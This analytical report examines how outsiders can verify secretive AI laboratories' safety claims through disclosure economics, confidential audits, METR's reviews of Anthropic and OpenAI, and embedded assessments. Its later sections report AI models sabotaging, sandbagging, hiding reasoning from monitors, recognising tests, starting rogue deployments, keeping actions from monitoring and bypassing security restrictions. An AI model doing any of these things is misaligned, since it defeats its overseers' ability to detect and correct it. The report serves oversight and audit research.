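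**Inviting an auditor** is the most promising candidate, because a careless laboratory is more likely to fail an audit than a careful one. How well this signal works depends on the penalty for failure and the auditor's accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory gains 100 if it passes, that the audit costs it 2 in fees and disruption, and that the auditor passes 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. If the laboratory can keep a failure secret, even a careless one should invite the auditor, since a 5 per cent chance of 100 is worth more than 2. If a failure becomes public and the laboratory loses 20 as a result, the careless laboratory can expect to lose 16 by applying, while the careful one can expect to gain 92. But if the auditor passes half of all false claims, the careless laboratory can expect to gain 38, and the penalty would have to rise above 96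 to deter it.

So outsiders can infer little from the invitation until they know whether the laboratory can suppress a bad result and how strict the auditor is, which depends partly on who pays it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses audits by outsiders who work inside a developer, considers an arrangement in which the public learns that an assessment took place but not what it found. It warns that readers might take participation as a sign that the developer's practices were adequate.

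### Does selling nothing separate safe laboratories from unsafe ones?

SSI's founders presented the lack of a product as a safety measure because it would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. The argument has some merit. A laboratory that wants quick revenue will not spend years selling nothing, so the policy screens out one kind of careless developer. It also prevents customers from misusing the model, since there are none.

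Staying off the market does not screen out a developer whose race towards superintelligence makes it careless. Such a laboratory would see early products as a distraction, much as SSI did. It would also avoid testing by the public, which it has more reason to fear than a careful laboratory does. The unsafe laboratory may therefore give up less than the safe one by staying off the market, whereas the separating condition requires it to give up more. Investors' money reduces the loss for both. And since most of the new AI laboratories have no commercial offering either, outsiders can't infer much about a laboratory's safety from its lack of one.

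Having no customers also removes an ordinary reason to be careful. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarizes a well-known model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they would lose expected future profits if they cheated. A laboratory with nothing on sale has no such profits to lose. Its investors may care more about whether the research works than whether it is safe.

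Selling nothing is thus a modest safety measure but a very poor signal of safety. It is not evidence that the best model lacks a dangerous capability (claim A) or that the controls work (claim B), and it gives the laboratory no reason to stop when a danger appears (claim C).

### When silence is bad news

There is a much more demanding way to read a secretive laboratory, which is to assume the worst about whatever it does not disclose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave this suspicion a rigorous basis. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product, and they are right to expect it. For laboratories, the argument needs five premises:

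1. Each laboratory knows how safe it is, and outsiders know that it knows.
2. It can prove its safety level. It may stay silent, but it cannot lie.
3. Proof costs nothing.
4. It always prefers that outsiders think it safer.
5. Outsiders think about why a silent laboratory is silent.

Suppose laboratories' safety levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at first every laboratory is silent. Outsiders assume each one is average, at 0.5. A laboratory at 0.9 is safer than outsiders assume, so it discloses, as does every other laboratory above 0.5. The laboratories that remain silent now average 0.25, so every one above 0.25 has a reason to disclose. This continues until only the least safe laboratory has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling, and through it outsiders learn how safe each laboratory is without requiring disclosure.

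Several of the argument's premises are doubtful for any secret laboratory, so the argument does not show that SSI's silence is damning. Premise 2 fails for claim C because no evidence available today can prove what a laboratory will decide in two years, so a laboratory's failure to provide such proof is not evidence against it. Premise 4 fails for a developer that does not care what outsiders think, and that case needs other remedies.

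Premise 1 is doubtful because a laboratory that has never tested its model for dangerous capabilities has no result to disclose. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) recounts Dye's 1985 finding that unraveling is incomplete when outsiders cannot tell whether a silent laboratory is hiding a result or has none. Suppose disclosure is free but outsiders think that half of all laboratories have not run the tests. A silent laboratory is then either untested, with an average score of 0.5, or tested and hiding a low score. The equilibrium threshold for disclosure is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and every tested laboratory that scores below it can hide among the untested ones. This also gives laboratories a reason not to run the tests.

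Bad findings would be harder to hide if the public knew that an assessment had taken place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a clause under which a developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. The paper is right that participation alone does not reveal what the assessors found. But once readers know that findings exist and that the developer chose to block them, they have good reason to suspect that the findings were bad.

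### What disclosure costs change

A secret laboratory would first dispute the third premise, that proof is free. Its main asset is proprietary information, which *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains Verrecchia's 1983 finding that the cost of disclosure creates a quality threshold, so a manager discloses information above the threshold and withholds information below it.

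It is easy to find the threshold in the example. Let disclosure cost *c*, in the same units as *x*, and let outsiders reward each laboratory with the safety level they expect of it. If every laboratory below some level *x*\* stays silent, the silent ones average *x*\*/2, and outsiders will treat each of them accordingly. A laboratory that discloses gets *x* − *c*. The one exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so

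*x*\* − *c* = *x*\*/2, which gives *x*\* = 2*c*.

If *c* is 0.2, every laboratory below 0.4 stays silent, and outsiders treat it as a 0.2. A laboratory at 0.35 is much safer than outsiders suppose, but disclosure would leave it with 0.15, so it stays silent. If *c* reaches 0.5, no laboratory discloses anything. Silence is still bad news on average in this model, but it no longer identifies the worst laboratory, and outsiders can conclude less from it as *c* rises.

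Sources disagree about how high the costs are. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges some costs. For example, rivals might start to race if they learned how much computing power a competitor devotes to internal AI research. But it judges most of the risks of disclosure to be minimal or manageable, and says developers may be reluctant to disclose stress test results that point to weak safeguards. If that is right, outsiders should be quite suspicious of missing results. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the costs of transparency to rise, and thinks that voluntary information-sharing between laboratories and the US government will probably prove insufficient as they do. In the example, the threshold rises as *c* rises, and more laboratories stay silent.

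The cost of disclosure may differ between laboratories. If safety and capability go together, as SSI's founders think, the safest laboratory may also have the most valuable secrets to lose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that costs rule out full disclosure only if some firms would do worse by disclosing than by letting the market assume the worst about them. Suppose disclosure costs each laboratory half of its *x*. If outsiders take silence to mean 0, every laboratory above 0 does better by disclosing, because it keeps the other half. If outsiders take silence to mean 0.5, even the best laboratory gains nothing by disclosing, so all the laboratories stay silent and their average is 0.5, as outsiders assumed. Both outcomes are stable, so how much outsiders learn depends on what they usually assume about a silent laboratory.

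A confidential audit reduces the loss from disclosure, *c*, because the auditor sees the secrets and the public sees only the conclusion. If the audit lowers *c* from 0.2 to 0.05 and outsiders fully trust the auditor's figure, which is a generous assumption, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The laboratory at 0.35 now commissions an audit and ends up with 0.30 instead of 0.2, while outsiders lower their estimate to 0.05 for laboratories that still refuse.

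Some laboratories would lose from the change. One at 0.15 used to be taken for a 0.2 if it stayed silent. Silence would now leave it worse off than an audit, so it will pay for one and be left with 0.10. Every laboratory below 0.25 loses, so a quarter of the industry, including some laboratories that would buy the audits, would have reason to oppose cheap confidential audits.

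## What an auditor bound to secrecy may tell the public

If the secret laboratory lets an auditor in under an NDA, what the public learns depends on three rights in the contract. The auditor has to be free to reach its own conclusion, publish it, and tell readers what it had to leave out.

A developer can grant one of these rights and refuse another. An auditor may be free to conclude that a model is dangerous but need the developer's consent before telling anyone. Another may be free to publish its conclusion but not to mention that the developer deleted half of the evidence. Readers of such a report cannot tell whether the developer removed unfavorable parts.

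Developers and evaluators were still negotiating these rights in October 2026. A month earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed. But as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets, according to sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

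CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluator that Anthropic set out ten days later. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can require redactions from those in the upper two, who may criticize the redactions in public as long as they don't reveal what was removed. METR is in the top tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. In mid-October SecureBio was still reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and it needed Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. CNA reported in October that METR and Redwood Research had agreed, in a pilot at OpenAI that summer, to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and that they could not independently disclose the redactions.

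### The 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR has described one such engagement in unusual detail. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means an AI acting on its own, against its makers' intentions, in a way that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. The argument rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

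Anthropic asked METR to criticize this argument, which is a smaller job than investigating the company. The work began on 20 August 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft, along with the planned redactions and their replacement text. It also shared an internal review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behavior, and the evidence behind its ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. Because METR had both versions of the report, it knew exactly what the public would not see and could criticize the redactions as well as the reasoning.

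METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it also published its disagreements. The main one was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without writing down reasoning that a monitor could catch, though METR thought this unlikely in a model this limited.

### The assurance checklist

An unredacted report still contains only what its authors chose to put in. METR therefore drew up an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that its own conclusions would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a brief explanation. It had done the same with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Anthropic's checklist had ten items, including these:

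- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability.
- The model had no surprising innovations that METR did not know about, such as a way of learning while in use.
- Nobody had seen the model play dumb in tests at any point in training, and monitoring that should have caught such behaviour was running.
- METR's access was good enough to draw out performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.
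- Anthropic was withholding nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities might be.

A checklist like this makes it harder for a developer to mislead by omission. A developer that has a better way of running the model can't later claim that nobody asked about it. If it confirmed in writing that no such method exists, it either lied or was careless. The item about surprising innovations would matter most at a laboratory like SSI, whose main asset may be a new way for machines to learn.

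METR published the questions but not the answers, and it didn't say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. Readers know that METR saw the answers and still agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, but they don't know which assumptions failed or how METR allowed for the failures. METR did ask Anthropic to let Anthropic employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

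METR also wanted to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is a weak check. If one employee in five (an invented figure) would notice a given false answer and mention it, one interview would have a 20 per cent chance of exposing the answer, and ten would have about an 89 per cent chance. Because METR gave the number of interviews, readers can give the check less weight than they would have if it had written only that it "interviewed staff".

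One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be unreliable. It concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's review treats the possibility of unwritten bad reasoning as a significant weakness in Anthropic's case.

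The first answer was probably an honest mistake, but it is still a reason to worry about the rest, because METR pursued only five topics in this much detail. It also could not directly verify some of what it received, such as Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind different models. The public knows about the mistake only because METR was free to describe how the review went. If its contract had let it publish only a verdict, METR could have reported the same low risk without anyone outside learning of the mistake.

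### Four tests for a redaction

Because of the NDA, Anthropic read METR's review before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for leaked secrets and would not approve or reject conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, and METR reported that the process had not altered its conclusions or tone. The outcome was good, but because the understanding was informal, METR's freedom depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A laboratory that disliked its audit might well have used the same process to dispute the review's wording and conclusions.

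Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the sabotage report itself. METR applied four tests:

1. **Scope:** what sort of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** does METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public?
3. **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
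4. **Materiality:** does any of the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found that Anthropic had removed fairly little. The deleted text covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each deletion where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest was intact. METR accepted both of Anthropic's stated reasons for the deletions, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets. It also found the balance between secrecy and disclosure reasonable, because it thought publishing the deleted text would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

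Materiality is the test that matters most to readers. The others mainly establish whether the developer behaved reasonably, but a reasonable redaction can still remove the one fact on which a conclusion depends. METR found that some redactions were material to its assessment. They concerned how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4 differed from its successor, Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers in the final report what kind of information it had shared, but they still cannot see the information itself. METR acknowledged that it had relied on redacted material when it agreed that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1, so readers have to trust METR on that point.

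METR's materiality test, as first stated, covered only redactions that bore on its disagreements with Anthropic. That would have excluded the evidence about Opus 4.1, on which METR and Anthropic agreed. METR in fact reported the redactions that were material to its whole assessment, which is the better rule because readers who rely on an auditor's approval need to know what it is based on.

### Agreement on other grounds

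METR's 2025 review assessed the last draft it received from Anthropic, after two months of discussion. An earlier version of the review had listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the published one listed 12, three of them significant. The discussion improved the final text, but readers could not easily tell how good Anthropic's case had been before METR helped to repair it. METR (2026) changed the procedure in March 2026. It received two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, published a review of each, and told readers to rely on its review of the earlier one. A developer's first draft is better evidence of how well the developer judges risk on its own.

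METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found several supporting claims weak, and suspected that Opus 4.6 had behaved better in some tests because it recognized them as tests. METR also wrote that it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

The gap between argument and conclusion was wider in May, in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how staff used the model, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a no. METR also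 thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it.

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. But it accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations since the release suggested that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating any important field.

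A newspaper could have summed up all three reviews by saying that METR agrees the risk is low. But in October 2025 METR thought Anthropic had mostly made its case, while in May 2026 it believed the conclusion even though it thought Anthropic had not. Someone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next risk report would draw opposite lessons from those two reviews.

In its March and May reviews, METR based some of its confidence on what happened after the public began using the model. A laboratory that releases nothing cannot supply this evidence. If the laboratory reviewed in May had released nothing, METR would have had only its own tests to weigh against a case that it found inadequate.

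### Four companies and a silent exit

METR had meanwhile tried to assess several developers at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns the danger that AI agents inside a company start a "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

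None of the four companies had the right to approve METR's report. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

METR's report opened with a statement that, except where the text noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR acknowledged that the companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details, and that it mentioned a removal only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It had set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies.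 For the same reason, it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. METR stands by its conclusions, but the companies had less need of a veto because METR was already leaving out some unflattering claims itself.

The weakest part of the arrangement was that, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without METR telling the public. The report covers the four companies that stayed, and a reader cannot tell from their names whether a fifth had started and left.

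Letting companies leave an assessment quietly can bias the public report. In an invented example, ten companies join an assessment, and the auditor finds serious problems at five of them. Four of those five leave quietly, while the other five companies all stay. The public report covers the remaining six companies, one of which has serious problems. Every statement in the report is accurate, but readers see a failure rate of 17 per cent when the true rate is 50 per cent.

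Letting companies withdraw secretly weakens reassuring findings more than alarming ones. If agents at the remaining companies could start a rogue deployment, that danger exists regardless of who left. But the finding that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust might have been false at a company that withdrew. METR's warning therefore deserves more weight than its reassurance, at least as a description of the industry.

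The right to leave also affects the companies that stay, because an auditor has a reason to give way on a disputed paragraph if it knows a participant can leave without embarrassment. METR named the silent exit as one of the concessions it made to keep good working relationships. The concession had some merit, since without it one or more of the four companies might have refused to take part in an untried process, and METR would then have learned and published less.

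METR could reduce the bias by naming the participants on the first day, so that any company that left would have to explain why. If that deterred companies, it could publish only the number that had started, though with so few large developers, people might guess the missing name. When an audit covers a single laboratory, leaving silently lets that laboratory hide a failure, so even a careless one risks little by inviting the auditor.

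### When the developer redacts most of the evidence

METR published further reviews of Anthropic in the autumn. METR's publication list includes one from 20 October 2026, on the section of Anthropic's August risk report about misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from thezvi's AI newsletter, which apparently refers to this review, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low, which would repeat the pattern of May.

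On 5 November METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research, having read both the private and public versions. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. The finding is still useful because it shows the direction of the error, so readers can revise their own estimates upwards without seeing the missing figures.

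METR published a second, larger study of Anthropic on the same day, after about 11 weeks of work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The acceleration was 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, compared with the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. Confidential access accounts for this change in a figure the public could use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

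The public saw little of the evidence behind the study's conclusions. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes passages saying that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's redaction statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), sets out the terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted. It admitted that the public would have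 to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal on a question of this importance.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument is serious and probably applies to much of what a secret laboratory would want to hide, which means that outsiders will be least able to check the most important findings.

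METR's statement gives only limited support for treating the redactions as evidence of a stronger case. thezvi took METR to be implying that it had such a case but wasn't allowed to publish it. However, the statement also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to fit it together. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it had no fee at stake. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, but it is not obvious which result would have suited it, since the finding that it was improving its models twice as fast would worry a regulator and might well please an investor.

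### Which wordings carry information

A sentence in a confidential opinion is informative if the auditor would have written something else had the facts been different, and if the contract would have allowed it. Suppose redaction removes important evidence from half of all audits. If auditors may disclose this and do so nine times out of ten, a statement that nothing important is missing should raise a reader's confidence that nothing is missing from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. If the contract forbids any mention of redactions, the report contains no such statement whether or not important evidence is missing, and the reader's confidence stays at 50 per cent.

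By this standard, developers' favorite phrases are often the least informative. "Independent experts reviewed our safety case" would be true whether the review ended in a pass or a failure. "The auditor had unprecedented access" compares the audit with earlier ones, which may have been poor. METR used the phrase in November about an assessment in which Anthropic still withheld a few pieces of relevant information as too sensitive. "Some information has been redacted" applies to almost every confidential audit, so readers learn little from it unless the auditor adds whether the missing information mattered.

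The value of "We found no evidence of sabotage" depends on how hard the auditor looked. "We agree that the risk is low" means more from METR than from an auditor that has never publicly disagreed with a client, but the May review shows that readers also need to know why the auditor agrees. The most informative statements in METR's reviews are ones that a developer would rarely volunteer: that the evidence was inadequate, that METR had interviewed one employee, that Anthropic had corrected an answer, and that the public report understated the acceleration.

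Auditors can also use standard wording, as accountants do when they issue a "qualified" opinion if they have reservations. METR is moving toward this with its redaction statements. Standard wording helps because if every auditor normally states whether the redactions mattered, readers will notice when one does not and ask why.

For claim A, that the secret laboratory's best model lacks a dangerous capability, a useful opinion could fit on half a page. The auditor would name the capability and the dates of its tests, explain how it knows it tested the best model, and state whether the tests alone support the claim or it relied on the laboratory's word. It would say how many employees it interviewed and report any answer that the laboratory had to correct. It would also state whether the laboratory had removed anything important, and whether the laboratory could have stopped publication or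 withdrawn without public notice. None of this would reveal to a rival how the laboratory trains its models.

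## What a confidential auditor is allowed to see

An auditor who is free to publish everything can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer shows them too little. A developer can let the auditor use the model, give them information about it, and let them talk to staff and inspect the systems it runs on. These kinds of access guard against different mistakes, so an auditor with plenty of one kind can still be badly wrong if they lack another.

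### The model, the documents and the people

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, the scores used to pick its next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal activity and train the model further.

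Evaluators with shallow access err mostly by missing what a model can do, because the access limits their elicitation. If they can test only the commercial product, usage limits may also prevent them from running enough trials. Reading the model's chain of thought helps them tell a refusal from a real inability, and log-probabilities make their measurements less noisy. Access to both matters first for claim A, which is about what the secret laboratory's best model can do.

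Information about the model can show an evaluator that they are running the wrong test. If the laboratory's staff doubled the model's score by giving it a tool the evaluator has never heard of, more time with the model might not reveal this, but the internal test results would. Such information also prevents false alarms, because an evaluator who doesn't know about a safeguard may overstate the danger.

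Claim B, that the internal controls work, depends on people and infrastructure. An auditor can read a policy requiring software to monitor everything the laboratory's agents do, but needs access to the live system to find the actions the software misses. The auditor can also learn from staff which rules everyone ignores.

The evaluator also needs enough time to use its access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the deepest access to models that are a step change in capability. A laboratory pursuing superintelligence by a new method hopes to build such a model.

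METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of good remote access. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, and it received a setup guide and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. This access provides useful evidence about what the model can do, but much less about whether OpenAI's controls would contain it, because METR worked through an API and relied on OpenAI's answers. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

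### How much deeper access is worth

The value of better access can be put in numbers, though the ones here are invented. A reader thinks a laboratory's claim is 70 per cent likely to be true. The auditor passes 95 per cent of true claims but, with shallow access, also passes 30 per cent of false ones. After a pass, the reader's confidence should be

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30) ≈ 88 per cent.

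If deeper access cuts the pass rate for false claims to 10 per cent, the same calculation gives about 96 per cent. The share of passed claims that are false would fall from about one in eight with shallow access to about one in 23, which is a large difference for a claim about a catastrophe. The gain in confidence looks small because the reader was fairly confident to begin with.

Deeper access can also make a failed audit more informative. Suppose a reader initially thinks a laboratory's claim is 70 per cent likely to be true. The auditor passes 30 per cent of false claims but, because it lacks context, only 80 per cent of true ones. If the laboratory fails, it can plausibly blame the auditor, and the reader should still think the claim 40 per cent likely. If deeper access lets the auditor pass 95 per cent of true claims, a failure should lower the reader's estimate to about 14 per cent.

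Access produces these gains only if it addresses the mistake the auditor would otherwise have made. For example, white-box access to the wrong model does not change how often a laboratory that is hiding a better model passes the audit.

### The case for working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose lead author is also Charnock, argues that this is the only practical way to examine some risks of internal use, because the evidence lies in live systems that a developer cannot safely send out. When embedded assessors find something unexpected, they can ask staff about it in person. They can also investigate faster when something goes wrong, because they already know the systems. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production already work on site.

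The first two tests of AI monitoring systems by embedded outsiders support the argument. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. From 21 July to 11 August that year, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, and a way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions. OpenAI said that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators did not verify the fixes. More vulnerabilities probably remain in both companies' systems, since one or two people found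 new ones within weeks.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* breaks the design of such an assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, people, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
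| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Ongoing presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | All of these, agreed in advance |
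| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board; later also a government body if others fail to act |

The paper also recommends that assessors get any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. This rule would suit the secret laboratory because it makes the developer justify withholding information, and only the developer knows what exists. An assessor can't ask by name for a document that nobody has mentioned.

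The continuous presence would help most with claim B, since the laboratory could not tidy up before a visit. It would help a little with claim C, the promise to stop. Assessors in the building would notice if the laboratory continued past its stopping point, and they could tell the board but could not make the laboratory stop.

### Six days on the Hugging Face case

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach was harder, and the investigators had less access. Two METR employees and Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt initially spent two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

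Without access to the model, the investigators could not run experiments. Logs show what the agents did, but to learn why, an investigator would want to put the same model in a slightly different situation and see whether it attacked again. There were also far too many logs for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

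OpenAI published its own account of the incident, which drew partly on this investigation. METR (2026) did not see that account before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the investigation's scope. METR also edited its report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI gave feedback that went beyond redactions. Even so, METR thought bringing in independent researchers early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, was very valuable. The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can learn a lot in six days about an incident the developer has admitted, but much weaker evidence that they would find incidents nobody has noticed.

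### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He called them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices and promised an ongoing arrangement. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no such commitment.

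Anthropic has partly kept its promise. In October it gave METR employee-level access. If METR worked continuously on the 11-week study it published on 5 November, the study began in late August, so the pledge cannot have prompted it. The March pilot was earlier still. The new part is therefore METR's standing access, which by mid-November was about a month old, too recent to show that the arrangement is ongoing. Anthropic also withheld some relevant information from METR as too sensitive. It is unclear whether an employee doing similar work could have seen it.

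*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document in which OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument built from such claims. OpenAI asks assessors to judge whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether its staff followed the case's conditions. It also asks for grey-box testing of its safeguards.

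On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to the announcement, the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between six technology companies and the US government, as ITPro reported. The four assessors' agreements with OpenAI differ a good deal.

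Apollo Research has the clearest terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the systems meant to control them, during training, evaluations and internal deployment. They will also examine whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted by thezvi. Apollo can publicly explain how the conditions limited its work.

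The terms for talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI approves a list of employees with whom Apollo may talk, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. The requirement for confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a stray remark is poor evidence. But an employee with bad news must expect management to hear it first and may therefore stay silent, in which case Apollo has no refusal to report.

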